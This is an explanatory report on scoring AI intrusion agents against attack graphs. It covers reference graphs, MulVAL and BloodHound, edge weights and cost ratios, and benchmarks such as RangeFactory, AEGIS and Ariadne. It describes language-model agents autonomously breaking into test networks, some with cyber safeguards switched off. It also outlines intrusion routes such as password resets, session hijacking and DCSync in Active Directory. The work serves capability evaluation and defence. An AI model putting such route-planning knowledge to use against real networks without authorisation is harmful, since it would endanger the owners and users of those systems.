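# Scoring AI intrusion agents' routes against attack graphs

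## What is an attack graph, and how can it grade an AI agent?

An attack graph is a map of the ways an intruder could move through a computer network. Its nodes are footholds, privileges or facts about the network, such as control of a mail server or knowledge of a password. Each edge is an attack step that leads from one node to another. Security researchers have used these graphs since the 1990s, mainly to help defenders see how small weaknesses combine into large ones. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) classified 70 varieties.

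Evaluators have more recently begun using attack graphs to grade AI systems. Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now break into test networks without human help. Evaluators who know the routes through a test network can use its attack graph as an answer key, grading the route the AI system took as well as whether it reached its target. An attack graph used this way is called a reference graph.

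### Agents, ranges and pass marks

An AI intrusion agent is a language model that issues commands in a loop. In the usual arrangement, which *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes, the model writes a command, and a person or a second program runs it on a computer that can reach the target network. The output is then added to the text the model reads before it writes its next command. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traces the move from the earliest systems, where a human typed the commands, to agents that call tools and read the results on their own. Penetration testing means attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before someone else does. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), an agent must also decide when to leave one attack path for another.

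Evaluators test these agents on a range, an isolated network built for practising or measuring attacks. One well-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, which takes a long chain of steps across several machines.

The simplest way to mark such a test is pass or fail, and most evaluators do roughly that. Of the 19 benchmarks that He and colleagues reviewed, 11 mainly report either plain success or success in at least one of several attempts. Only four give partial credit. He and colleagues object that pass-or-fail scoring gives an agent that completes every step but the last the same zero as an agent that never seriously tried.

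Successful runs have the opposite problem, because a pass mark makes them all look alike, whatever their cost or route. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) ran an agent three times in its standard configuration against a practice machine called Bob, and it took full control every time. The runs all started from the same foothold, but the model time they used ranged from $1.84 to $10.28. Routes from that foothold to full control also differed across six runs on Bob, made up of these three and three more with an added memory feature. In one run, the agent completed the whole route in a single task. In another, one approach failed and the agent got in with a password it had recovered.

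Repeating the test shows how reliably an agent succeeds. In a study cited by He and colleagues, five agents each attempted the same scenario 100 times, with success rates from 25% to 85%. Those rates don't show whether the most reliable agent found a short way in or kept taking a long one.

The problem gets worse as agents improve, because a test that every agent passes can't show which is better. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The success rate distinguishes Sol from the two Astra models, but not the Astra models from each other.

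### The formal definition

Sheyner and colleagues gave a precise definition of an attack graph in 2002, in a paper that appears again in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), a report for the US Air Force. Their graph has four parts:

- a set of states Q, where each state describes the whole network at one moment, including what the intruder controls;
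- a set of transitions τ, each a pair of states (q, q′) such that one action by the intruder turns q into q′;
- a set of starting states Q₀, drawn from Q;
- a set of goal states Q\*, also drawn from Q, in which the intruder has what they came for.

A transition from q to q′ exists when some action's preconditions hold in q and its effects hold in q′. An attack is a sequence of states q₀, q₁, …, qₙ that begins in Q₀ and ends in Q\*, where each step is a transition in τ. Jha, Sheyner and Wing, in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, use the same structure and label each state with the facts that are true in it.

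In the 2002 paper's example, each action in an attack creates a condition that the next one needs. Two machines sit behind a firewall, and the intruder wants administrator rights on the one that holds a database. In one attack, the intruder takes over the other machine from outside, alters the database machine so that it trusts the compromised one, uses that trust to log in as an ordinary user, and then gains administrator rights.

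Two kinds of branching matter for grading. An intruder has an OR choice when any one of several edges will do, and faces AND conditions when a step needs several things at once. For example, one action in Sheyner's example works only against a machine with two separate misconfigurations. A state-enumeration graph, where each node is a complete state of the network, doesn't show AND conditions separately because each state already includes every fact an action could require. A logical attack graph has to show them because each of its nodes is a single fact or step.

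Suppose a payroll server accepts connections only from the finance office and requires a password. An intruder needs a foothold in the finance office AND the password, which might come from a manager's laptop OR an unprotected file. An intruder who succeeds has therefore followed two branches that meet at the payroll server, so no single path through the graph includes every step they needed.

A route is any set of edges sufficient to take an intruder from the starting position to the goal. The edges need not form a chain. Adding an unnecessary edge to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient, so a count of routes should include only sets that stop being sufficient if any edge is removed.

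### An example network

Every worked calculation uses the same small invented network. It has seven machines: the intruder's starting machine S, a web server W, a mail server M, an administrator's workstation A, a backup server B, a print server P, and a database D, which is the goal. Each node in the attack graph stands for a foothold on one machine. Wachter notes that many attack graphs use machines or other assets as nodes because this gives an overview without the detail of each exploit.

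| Edge | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| S-W | starting machine to web server | 2 |
| W-D | web server to database | 6 |
| S-M | starting machine to mail server | 1 |
| M-A | mail server to admin workstation | 2 |
| A-D | admin workstation to database | 2 |
| S-B | starting machine to backup server | 4 |
| B-D | backup server to database | 3 |
| M-P | mail server to print server | 3 |

Each step's effort is given in arbitrary units. A real evaluation could measure it in hours, commands, dollars of model time or the risk of setting off an alarm.

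Three routes reach the database. The route through the web server has a total weight of 2 + 6 = 8, the one through the mail server and the admin workstation has 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the one through the backup server has 4 + 3 = 7. The route with the lowest total weight also has the most steps. Each step requires a foothold only on the machine it starts from, so the network has OR choices but no AND conditions, and all three routes are simple chains.

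The print server is a dead end because an intruder can get in but can't move from it to any other machine. Defenders often have no use for such a node. Sheyner and colleagues wanted their graphs to be "succinct", meaning that they contain only states from which the intruder can still reach the goal. That rule would delete P from a graph whose nodes are machines, since no edge runs from P towards D. (A graph of complete network states would keep the visit to P, because an intruder who holds the print server still holds the mail server and can continue from there.) A grader needs the dead end in the reference graph, because otherwise an agent's detour to the print server matches nothing and the grader can't measure how much worse the detour made the route.

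### A run is more than a route

A run is one complete attempt by an agent, including every command that made no progress. The commands in a run are ordered in time and can include repetitions, failures and changes of approach. A successful run contains at least one route, usually mixed with other commands.

In the example run, the agent takes over the mail server, then moves to the print server and finds nothing there. It goes back to its starting machine, takes over the web server and reaches the database from there.

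| Order | Edge | Cost | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S-M | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | M-P | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | S-W | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | W-D | 6 | 12 |

The agent's steps have a total weight of 12, of which 8 belongs to the route it completes and 4 to the mail and print servers. After reaching the print server, the agent still held the mail server, and it could have gone from there to the admin workstation and then the database for an added weight of 4. It went through the web server instead, which added 8. Whether the agent had any way of knowing about the lower-weight route is important to the fairness of the grade.

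Singer and colleagues describe a run like this on a network modelled on the one breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The agent took over a web server that gave no further access, tried the other web server, found login details there in plain text, and used them to get into the databases. This run would get the same pass mark as one that had picked the right web server first.

### What a grader needs

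Grading a run against a graph requires a reference graph, a way to match the agent's actions to edges, a weight for each edge, and a scoring rule. Changing any of these can change the grade.

An agent can only get credit for a step that is in the reference graph, so the graph has to be made before grading. Singer and colleagues handwrote a reference solution, modelled on an attack graph, for each network on which they analysed failures. They also wrote correct commands for each task in the solution.

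Matching an agent's actions to edges is harder than the table above suggests, because agents issue commands, often a great many, without labeling them by edge. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, the agent executed 108 commands, and one of them returned more than 30,000 characters of output. The researchers defined a task as a sequence of commands that reaches a state in the attack graph, then read the logs themselves to decide which tasks the agent had attempted. Matching activity to a graph is a much older idea than AI agents. Jha and colleagues proposed that intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, could match alerts to edges and so predict where an intruder was heading. Matching errors directly affect the score. If the person or program doing the matching misses the move to the print server, the example run's total cost comes out as 9 instead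 of 12.

Edge weights determine what counts as a good route, and leaving them out is not a neutral choice. If an evaluator only counts steps, every edge in the example network has a weight of 1. The routes through the web server and the backup server then total 2 each, and the route through the mail server and admin workstation totals 3. That route was the best under the original weights and is now the worst, while the agent's run, despite its detours, now ends on a route as short as any in the network.

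The scoring rule turns the run into a grade after the agent's actions have been matched to the graph and assigned costs. One rule could compare the cost of the route the agent completed, 8, with that of the lowest-cost route available, 5. Another could count everything the agent did and compare 12 with 5. Either comparison gives a cost ratio, which is the lowest possible cost divided by the agent's cost. A third rule could ignore cost and count the routes the agent found, in this case one out of three. These rules measure different things about the same run, and probably no single one deserves to be called the score.

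The four are not equally difficult in every test. Crepco's *Ariadne* gives an agent a graph of weaknesses in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users, computers and permissions in an organisation's network. The agent explores the graph through a few query tools and has to find a path from an ordinary account to control of the whole domain. The benchmark then compares its answer with the true shortest path. Since the agent never touches a live machine, its answer already consists of edges, so the matching problem almost disappears, though the benchmark still has to check whether the agent made any of them up. The test therefore covers planning an intrusion but not carrying it out.

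### Why not use a checklist?

Evaluators who want more detail than pass or fail usually break the known solution into a checklist of steps and count how many the agent completes. The Last Ones works this way, with 32 steps in nine milestones. Lovelace and colleagues also used checklists, with 14 steps for each of two machines. They wrote the steps using at least two independent published solutions, before looking at any of the agents' transcripts. They credited a step only if the transcript contained direct evidence of it, and did not accept the model's own claim as evidence.

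Checklists are good at describing failed attacks. An older system in the same study, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, never took control of Bob, but it completed 7 of the 14 steps, and the checklist shows where it stalled. It isn't clear that a reference graph would show more about this failure.

A fixed list of steps assumes one route, so it can misgrade agents when there is more than one way in. A checklist for the example network might follow the easiest route (S-M, M-A, A-D). The agent in the example run would score one out of three on this checklist, although it reached the database. A second agent that gave up after reaching the admin workstation would score two out of three, and so rank above the agent that succeeded.

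Lovelace and colleagues anticipated this problem and accepted other valid routes, so any run that solved the machine automatically scored 14 out of 14. This is fairer, but the score can't distinguish between successful runs. The six successful runs on Bob all got full marks, although their routes differed and their costs varied widely. The researchers wrote no checklist for a third machine, Metasploitable 2, because it has several independent weaknesses and no single intended route.

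Some scoring schemes fall between a list and a graph. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) uses eleven milestones, which people judge by hand against the known solution, and allows for both parallel paths and fixed sequences among them. The milestones effectively form a small graph, but its nodes are general stages of any intrusion, such as finding a workable way to gain higher privileges, so two agents that pass through the same stages on different machines get the same marks. AutoPenBench, a benchmark described in *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), also uses milestones, which it converts into a progress rate between 0 and 1. This rate measures how far an agent got before it failed and hardly reflects which route it chose.

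A checklist also works as well as a graph for many tests. If a range has only one way through, its attack graph is a single chain, and ticking off the steps is the same as following the edges. Much current testing uses ranges like this. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a system that has produced 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains, and its evaluation concentrates on linear ones. *MazeRunner* (2026) classes two widely used collections of targets as linear and contrasts them with a machine that has several possible paths and misleading dead ends, where existing agents struggle. Graphs are useful for branching targets like that machine, but the benefit has to be large enough to justify the extra work. He and colleagues point out that even milestone scoring takes far more annotation work than pass or fail and makes systems harder to compare.

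Agents also find ways in that nobody wrote down. The systems tested in *AgentCyberRange* (2026) identified vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's list. AISI planted no deliberate route in Zero Energy, but models still broke in. A checklist can't be copied from an intended route when there isn't one. A reference graph can still cover such a network if a person or program can work out the edges its builders did not plan.

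## How are reference graphs produced, and why can they not list every route?

Evaluators can draw a reference graph from a known solution, generate it from a description of the network, or choose a graph first and build a network to match. All three methods can miss edges that an intruder could use, and generation can also add edges that don't work. Even a correct graph rarely comes with a list of its routes, because the number of routes can grow much faster than the graph.

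### Drawing the graph by hand

The most direct method is to write down each step of a known solution as an edge, as Singer and colleagues did for the networks in their failure analysis. This suits small networks, but in the 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing reprinted, Sheyner and colleagues considered it impractical for graphs of more than a hundred nodes.

Working out the routes can also take far longer than drawing them. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-day 2025 exercise for network defenders, for which experts spent up to 30 person-months preparing two attack paths.

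A hand-drawn graph contains only the routes its author knew about. Suppose whoever drew the example network's graph overlooked the step from the mail server to the admin workstation (M-A). The lowest-cost route in the graph would then be the one through the backup server, at 7, when the true minimum is 5. An agent that went straight through the web server, at a cost of 8, would get a cost ratio of 7/8 (0.88) instead of 5/8 (0.63), and the evaluator couldn't tell from that result that the graph was wrong. An agent that took the overlooked route would get 7/5 (1.4). A cost ratio can't exceed 1 if the graph is complete, so the evaluator would then know that an edge was missing.

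### Generating every state of the network

A program can find routes that nobody planned if it has a description of the network and of the attacks an intruder might use. Sheyner and colleagues based theirs on a model checker, software that tests whether a system can ever enter a forbidden state. They used many variables to describe the services on each machine, the connections between machines and the intruder's privileges, and wrote a rule for each kind of attack. The user then states a property that should always hold, for example that the intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine.

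An ordinary model checker stops once it has found one way to break the property. Sheyner and colleagues modified a model checker called NuSMV to return all of them, in four steps:

1. Find every state the intruder can reach from the start.
2. Keep the states from which the intruder can still reach a forbidden state.
3. Keep the transitions between the remaining states.
4. Mark which of the remaining states are starting states and which are the intruder's goals.

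They proved that the resulting graph is exhaustive, meaning that it contains a sequence of actions as an attack if and only if that sequence breaks the property in the model. The proof applies only to the model, which may differ from the real network. If the model has a firewall setting wrong or lacks a rule for some kind of attack, the graph will also be wrong.

State-enumeration graphs also get large quickly. Sheyner's two-machine example, with four kinds of attack, took 91 bits to describe, which allows 2⁹¹ states, though the intruder could reach only 101. Adding two machines, four kinds of attack, and some further vulnerabilities and firewall settings raised the number of reachable states to 6,190. The finished graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, later ran the same tool on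 a network of ten machines with five vulnerabilities each and got a graph of 10 million edges.

Much of this growth comes from combinations of largely unrelated footholds. The example network has only seven footholds, including the starting machine, but the intruder can reach 37 different states. Without the database, there are 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 states. The intruder may or may not hold the web server, and may or may not hold the backup server. The mail server's side has five possibilities: nothing, the mail server alone, or the mail server with the admin workstation, the print server or both. In 17 of the 20 states, the intruder holds a machine that leads to the database, so each of those has a second version in which the intruder also holds the database, bringing the total to 37.

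### Recording facts instead of states

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) introduced a program of the same name that starts from a list of separate facts and never describes the whole network at once. The facts include which vulnerabilities each machine has, which services it runs, which connections the network permits, and who has accounts where. Scanning tools supply many of these facts automatically, while an administrator enters the user accounts by hand.

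MulVAL combines the facts using rules of the form L₀ ← L₁, …, Lₙ, which means that L₀ is true whenever L₁ to Lₙ are all true. Two of its rules, put into ordinary language, are:

- If a program has a flaw that lets an outsider take it over, and the intruder can reach the port on which the program listens, then the intruder can run code on that machine with the program's privileges.
- If the intruder can run code on one machine, and the network lets that machine reach a port on another, then the intruder can reach that port.

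In effect, MulVAL applies its rules until they produce nothing new. In the example network, it would start with the intruder's control of machine S. If S can reach a flawed program on the web server, the intruder gets a foothold there. The rules can then use that foothold as a fact to derive another on the database. MulVAL stores each fact it derives, which saves work and stops the program from running forever when two facts each imply the other.

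In a 2006 paper, Ou and colleagues turned the record of these derivations into a logical attack graph, defined as a tuple (Nᵣ, Nₚ, N_d, E, L, G). Nᵣ is the set of rule applications, Nₚ the facts given as input, and N_d the facts that MulVAL derived. The edges in E link each derived fact to the rule applications that produce it, and each rule application to the facts it needs. L gives every node its label, and G is the intruder's goal.

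In this graph, derived facts are OR nodes and rule applications are AND nodes. In the previous section's example, access to the payroll server would come from a single rule application that needs both the foothold and the password. The password would be a derived fact with two rule applications, one for each place the intruder might find it.

The 2006 paper also gives bounds on the graph's size and the time needed to build it. The most demanding MulVAL rule involves two machines, one that the intruder holds and one reachable from it. A network of N machines has about N² such pairs, so the number of derivation steps and the size of the graph grow at most in proportion to N². Building the graph from the recorded steps takes time of order N² log N with the look-up table that the researchers used. They also timed the whole process on simulated networks of up to 1,000 machines. In the worst case,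 where every machine could connect to every other, the time grew faster than N² but slower than N³.

### Assuming that intruders never lose ground

Logical graphs stay small because they assume that one successful attack never destroys the preconditions of another (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage*). Ammann and colleagues introduced this assumption in 2002. It means that an intruder can gain privileges but never lose them, so the graph can show each privilege once, without recording which ones the intruder held at the same time or the order in which they were gained. For the example network, this reduces the 37 states to seven footholds.

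The assumption isn't always true. For example, an exploit might crash the service it attacks and close that way in. Ou and colleagues argue that this matters little, because almost all attacks stem from how the network is configured, and a rule can capture those causes without following every detail. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that methods based on the assumption can't represent real-world situations.

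For defenders who want to find and fix weaknesses, Ou and colleagues are probably right. Grading is harder because AI agents can lose access they have gained. Tung and colleagues ran OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, three times against a realistic network. Its connection to a machine it had taken over became unstable eight times, and whenever a connection died, the agent repeated the same exploit to get back in. In a logical graph, a foothold is permanent once gained, so no edge represents regaining it. The evaluator has to decide whether each repeat counts against the agent.

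Stealth causes a similar difficulty. Sheyner and colleagues looked for routes that reach the goal without setting off an alarm, and each state in their model records whether one has gone off. An attack can make "no alarm so far" false, so a logical graph that assumes facts stay true once established can't treat it as an ordinary fact.

### How good are generated graphs?

MulVAL can only find attacks that its rules describe. The 2005 version had no rules for flaws that only leak or corrupt data, because the vulnerability database it relied on did not specify which data was at risk. The default rules also leave out weaknesses in network protocols and attacks over wireless connections, as Stan, Bitton and colleagues point out in *Extending Attack Graphs to Represent Cyber-Attacks in Communication Protocols and Modern IT Networks* (2019). They wrote rules for some of these. Tayouri and colleagues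 found 938 publications that mention MulVAL, of which 38 added rules. BloodHound, a separate graph generator for Windows networks, maps permissions in Active Directory.

A recent test suggests that a generated graph can differ greatly from the routes that matter. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) fed MulVAL the output of three scanning tools and used language models to help write rules for web attacks. They tried the result on 54 web-security challenges whose source code and published solutions showed which classes of vulnerability a solver needed to exploit.

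MulVAL produced a graph that reached a goal for each of the 54 challenges, typically in under half a minute. On average, however, the graphs contained only 53.7% of the vulnerability classes that a solver needed. Twenty-eight graphs contained every needed class, 24 contained none, and two contained half. On average, 83.9% of the paths matched none of the needed classes, and Stevanovic and Wachter call these paths noise.

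These errors would distort scores. For the 24 challenges with no coverage, an agent that solved the challenge as intended would exploit a vulnerability missing from the graph. The grader would have no edge to match with the agent's decisive step, and might mark a successful agent as having taken a wrong route.

The effect of the noise depends on whether those paths work. Stevanovic and Wachter note that some could be successful alternatives to the published solution, but they classified paths by comparing them with the known vulnerability classes and did not test them. Paths that work belong in the reference graph, but false ones can badly distort the scores. Suppose a generated graph of the example network contained a false edge from the mail server straight to the database, with a cost of 1. The lowest-cost route in the graph would then have a cost of 2, so an agent that took the best real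 route, with a cost of 5, would get a cost ratio of only 0.4.

Noise would also lower route coverage. On a challenge with the average amount of noise, an agent that found every real path would score about 16% if none of the noise worked. Off-route work is a safer measure because it depends on what the agent did, not on what else was in the graph.

### Building the network to fit the graph

Evaluators who build their own networks can plan the routes in advance and check that they work. The system in *RangeFactory* starts with 239 small environments, each with one known vulnerability. AI agents have already attacked each environment and recorded what the attack requires and what access it gives. The system uses these records to join vulnerabilities into chains. For instance, a flaw that only lets the intruder read files can't come before one that requires the intruder to run commands.

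In the published ranges, each chain has three steps and crosses a network of three layers, with one vulnerable machine per layer. The system considered 23,789 combinations and rejected all but 1,840 before building anything. It then built those 1,840 and had an AI agent attack each one, with instructions for the individual steps. A range passed if the agent reached hidden objectives in the right order. The 1,148 ranges that passed are the 287 chains in four versions each, which differ in the number of other machines around the chain.

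Running the whole chain revealed failures that other checks missed. In a separate sample of 200 candidates, 190 passed checks that their machines and services worked, but the agent could complete the attack in only 120. Each vulnerability had been exploitable alone, but some exploits failed when the attack had to come from a different machine or when the network blocked a connection they needed.

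A run that follows the planned chain from start to finish proves that the chain is real. A failed run does not prove that a range is impossible to complete, since a second model completed 12 of the 150 rejected ranges it retried.

A successful run also doesn't rule out other attack chains, as *RangeFactory* states. Its graphs leave out the surrounding machines, which number more than 40 in the largest version, so the time an agent spends on them matches nothing in the graph. If one of them offered a shortcut, the agent could beat the supposed best route. The successful run is also weak evidence of how much effort each step should take, because the agent that validated the range had instructions, which the tested agents don't have.

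### Testing every edge with full access

Tung and colleagues combined generation with testing. They built the AEGIS system to prepare attack scenarios for defence exercises, but it also produces an attack graph. AEGIS has administrator access to the entire network. It lists the software on every machine, tests which ports each machine can reach on every other, and searches public sources for exploits that might apply. It also uses language models to suggest ways of exploiting poor configuration or deceiving users.

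An AI agent then tries each exploit against the real target. To show success, the agent must create a file at a particular place on the target, and AEGIS uses its administrator access to check for it. Only exploits that pass go into the graph, with a record of the access each one requires and gives. This should keep out most of the false edges that a scanner's output would suggest.

Because exploits that work separately can fail in sequence, AEGIS also runs complete attacks. Each step takes 10 to 20 minutes, so trying every sequence is impractical. AEGIS therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, which favours branches that have looked promising so far but still tries the others sometimes.

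On a network of 46 machines, AEGIS found and carried out an attack that gave it control of the server that manages the organisation's accounts. It also found open ports, default passwords and loose firewall rules that the network's builders had not intended, which are the kinds of weakness a hand-drawn graph tends to miss.

AEGIS also has gaps. It relies largely on published software vulnerabilities, while the human experts who wrote scenarios for the same exercise also used attacks on the design of Active Directory. The two AEGIS scenarios involved compromising three and four machines, compared with 11 and 28 in the human ones, partly because the experts spread their attacks to many machines at once. If the testing agent can't get an exploit to work, AEGIS leaves the edge out of the graph, even if it is real. This could be a serious problem when the agent being evaluated is much more capable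 than the one that made the graph.

Tested and untested graphs tend to be wrong in opposite directions. If every edge in a graph works but some real edges are missing, its lowest-cost route costs at least as much as the true lowest-cost route, so the cost ratios are either right or too high. If a graph has every real edge plus some false ones, its lowest-cost route costs no more than the true one, so the ratios are either right or too low. An evaluator with one graph of each kind could give a range for the score, but it is hard to be sure that any generated graph has every real edge.

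On a single network, both errors multiply every agent's cost ratio by the same number, so they don't change the ranking. Averaging results over several networks with different errors can change it.

### Why a small graph can have a million routes

Suppose an evaluator has a perfect graph of a larger network, with 60 machines in six layers of ten. The intruder's starting machine can reach all ten machines in the first layer. Each machine in a layer can reach all ten in the next, and each machine in the last layer can reach the goal. The graph has 10 + (5 × 100) + 10 = 520 edges.

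A route goes through one machine in each of the six layers. Each layer has ten machines, so there are 10⁶, or one million, routes. A state records whether the intruder holds each of the 60 machines, so there are up to 2⁶⁰ states, even without counting the goal.

| Layers of ten | Edges | Routes | Possible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 2²⁰ (about a million) |
| 4 | 320 | 10,000 | 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) |
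| 6 | 520 | 1,000,000 | 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) |

In Sheyner's first example, the intruder could reach only a tiny fraction of the possible states. Here the intruder can reach about 99.5% of them, because the only restriction is that it must hold a machine in one layer before entering the next.

Logical generation avoids the growth in states but not the growth in routes. Two more layers add 200 edges but multiply the number of routes by 100. Ou and colleagues found that the original version of MulVAL, which printed attack paths one at a time, produced a huge number of paths on a real network of only 20 machines. They solved this by outputting the graph itself, which contains all the routes without listing them.

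An evaluator who wants to test everything would need far longer to test every route than every edge. *RangeFactory* reports that setting up and first testing a candidate range took 16.2 minutes on average. At that rate, testing 520 edges one after another would take about six days, and testing a million routes would take about 31 years.

AND conditions complicate the definition of a route. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (Polad, Puzis and Shapira, 2019) defines an attack path in a logical graph as a set of nodes that contains the goal, an exploit for each privilege in the set that yields that privilege, and everything those exploits need. The cost of the path is the sum of its vulnerabilities' costs.

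Taken literally, this definition can go wrong on loops, which Ou and colleagues found in their own graphs. An intruder with full control of a machine can change its files, and an intruder who can change its files can plant a program that gives full control. Because each privilege leads to the other, the two could count as a complete path for an intruder who never got in. A grader therefore also has to check that the steps can be ordered so that each step's requirements are met before it is taken.

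### Scoring without a full list

The cost ratio doesn't require a list of routes. In the six-layer network, a program can work forward one layer at a time, recording the lowest cost of reaching each machine. It considers each of the 520 edges once and finds the exact cost of the lowest-cost route. Graphs with AND conditions are harder because two branches may share a step whose cost should be counted only once. No known method is fast for every such graph. Polad and colleagues used a planner, a general program for finding the lowest-cost set of actions that achieves a goal.

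Route coverage is a poor way to compare agents when a network has very many routes. In the six-layer network, an agent that found three different routes would have a coverage of 0.0003%, and one that found six would have 0.0006%. Edge coverage is more informative, since each route uses seven of the 520 edges and a well-chosen set of 100 routes uses them all.

Evaluators who want to compare an agent with particular routes can limit the list to the k routes that require the least effort, where k might be 10 or 100. The idea is almost as old as attack graphs. Phillips and Swiler, in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, described a tool that could identify the set of paths that required little effort or had a high chance of success.

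A list of the k lowest-cost routes keeps the cost ratio exact, because it includes the lowest-cost route, but route coverage becomes the share of those k routes that the agent found. That share can depend on an arbitrary choice of routes. If every edge in the six-layer network has a cost of 1, every route has a cost of 7, and there is no reason to list one set of k routes over another. The lowest-cost routes may also be nearly identical, differing in a single machine.

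Sampling routes at random represents the whole network more fairly. From 1,000 random routes, an evaluator can estimate what share of all routes has a lower cost than the agent's, usually to within about three percentage points. But the sample is a poor basis for the cost ratio. If one route in the six-layer network has a lower cost than all the others, the sample has a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. The sample can't reliably measure route coverage either, because it will almost certainly not include the few routes an agent finds.

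Palma and Angelini have proposed analysis-driven generation, which builds the graph in stages and prioritises paths relevant to the analyst's question. The analyst can get estimates before the graph is complete. If the question is about low-cost routes, the lowest cost found so far is an upper limit on the true minimum, so a cost ratio based on it could be too high but not too low. Measuring exact route coverage would still require the complete graph.

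All of these substitutes focus on routes that succeed, so they leave out dead ends. They therefore can't be used for information-relative scores, which compare the agent with the best strategy available to someone who knew only what the agent knew. A good strategy for exploring an unfamiliar network depends on how many dead ends there are and what they look like from outside. Evaluators who want such a score need the whole compact graph, including dead ends.

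The least demanding option is to check only the route the agent took. The evaluator confirms that each step worked and gave the agent something the next step needed. This is possible even on a range like Zero Energy, where nobody planned a route. For the example run, the evaluator would establish that the agent spent 8 on its completed route and 4 on off-route work. They would not learn that a route costing 5 was available, so they could not calculate a cost ratio.

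## Can BloodHound graphs serve as the reference for Windows networks?

A BloodHound graph is a good first draft of a reference graph for a Windows network, but an evaluator has to add missing steps, test the edges and assign weights to them before scoring agents against it. BloodHound maps who can take control of what in Active Directory. The security company SpecterOps maintains it, and both attackers and defenders use it. It builds its graph from the network's records, so nobody has to draw the permissions by hand.

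### How BloodHound turns a directory into a graph

Active Directory divides its records of users, groups and computers into domains, each run by servers called domain controllers. Members of a group called Domain Admins control everything in their domain, so that group is the usual goal of an intrusion.

The idea of treating these records as an attack graph predates BloodHound. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) traces it to Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, who described the "identity snowball attack" in 2009. In this attack, an intruder takes over one computer, captures the login details of the people using it, and uses those to take over more computers.

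In BloodHound, each user, group or computer is a node. According to SpecterOps' *About BloodHound Edges*, an edge always points in the direction of attack or privilege. For example, a MemberOf edge from a user to a group means the user has all the group's privileges. An AdminTo edge means a user or group has administrator rights on a computer. A HasSession edge runs from a computer to a user logged in to it, because an intruder who controls the computer may be able to take over that user's account.

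SpecterOps calls an edge traversable if control of the first node gives an intruder enough control of the second to use its outgoing edges too. Its *Traversable Edges* gives the example of a Service Desk group that can reset the password of a user called Bob without knowing his current one. An intruder who controls an account in the group can set a new password, log in as Bob and use his rights.

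Traversable edges form routes. SpecterOps' *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples* (2025) describes a user who belongs to a group that has full control of a domain. The user has no direct edge to the domain but is connected to it by a two-edge path through the group.

Some steps need two permissions at once, which makes them AND conditions. For instance, an intruder needs two permissions on a domain to copy its password data. BloodHound marks both as non-traversable, and when it finds them together, it adds a single traversable edge called DCSync. Combining permissions into one edge keeps every path a simple chain, but it only works for combinations that BloodHound's developers have written rules for.

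To search for a path, the user chooses a start node and an end node, and BloodHound looks for traversable edges that connect them. Its shortest path is the one with the fewest edges, or hops, which a program can find by searching outwards from the start node one hop at a time until it reaches the end node. Users can also exclude some types of edge, as SpecterOps explains in its guide to the search page. Two evaluators who excluded different types could therefore get different shortest paths from the same directory and give the same run different grades.

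### Why the fewest hops may not be the least work

Every BloodHound edge has a source, a target and the time when BloodHound last recorded it, but none of these measures difficulty. The documentation for each type of edge describes how to exploit it and avoid detection, but in prose that a shortest-path query can't use.

*Not all paths are equal* (2019), a blog post by a security practitioner, shows that hop counts can mislead. In its example, BloodHound puts User A six hops from Domain Admins, but those hops are nested group memberships, so User A already has an administrator's powers. User B is only three hops away, through remote login to a domain controller where an administrator is also logged in, but must still gain higher privileges on that controller and then take over the administrator's account.

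The post proposes giving each type of edge one cost for difficulty and another for the risk of setting off an alert:

| Edge | Meaning | Difficulty | Alert risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemberOf | belongs to a group | 5 | 5 |
| AdminTo | has administrator rights on a computer | 20 | 20 |
| ForceChangePassword | can reset a user's password | 30 | 30 |
| HasSession | computer has this user logged in | 40 | 40 |
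| CanRDP | can log in to a computer remotely | 100 | 70 |

User A's path has six MemberOf edges, so its difficulty is 6 × 5 = 30. User B's path has one CanRDP edge, one HasSession edge and one MemberOf edge, so its difficulty is 100 + 40 + 5 = 145. If an agent controls both accounts and the grader counts hops, the agent gets a cost ratio of 1 for using User B and 3/6 (0.5) for using User A. If the grader uses difficulty instead, the agent gets 1 for using User A and 30/145 (0.21) for using User B.

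The post describes these costs as "purely arbitrary" and based on personal experience. Rough costs are still probably better than counting a group membership, which takes no action to use, the same as a remote login. An evaluator can check whether the agents' ranking changes under a different set of costs.

### Ariadne's test of planning

Ariadne, Crepco's planning benchmark, already uses a BloodHound-style graph as an answer key. One program generates synthetic directories in BloodHound's format, and another checks each hop of the agent's path to Domain Admins.

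Crepco tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on graphs of two sizes, and scored 37 runs. The agents were correct in 31 of them (83.8%). They found 30 real paths, and all 30 were the shortest available. (A correct answer can presumably also be that no path exists, which would account for the other run.)

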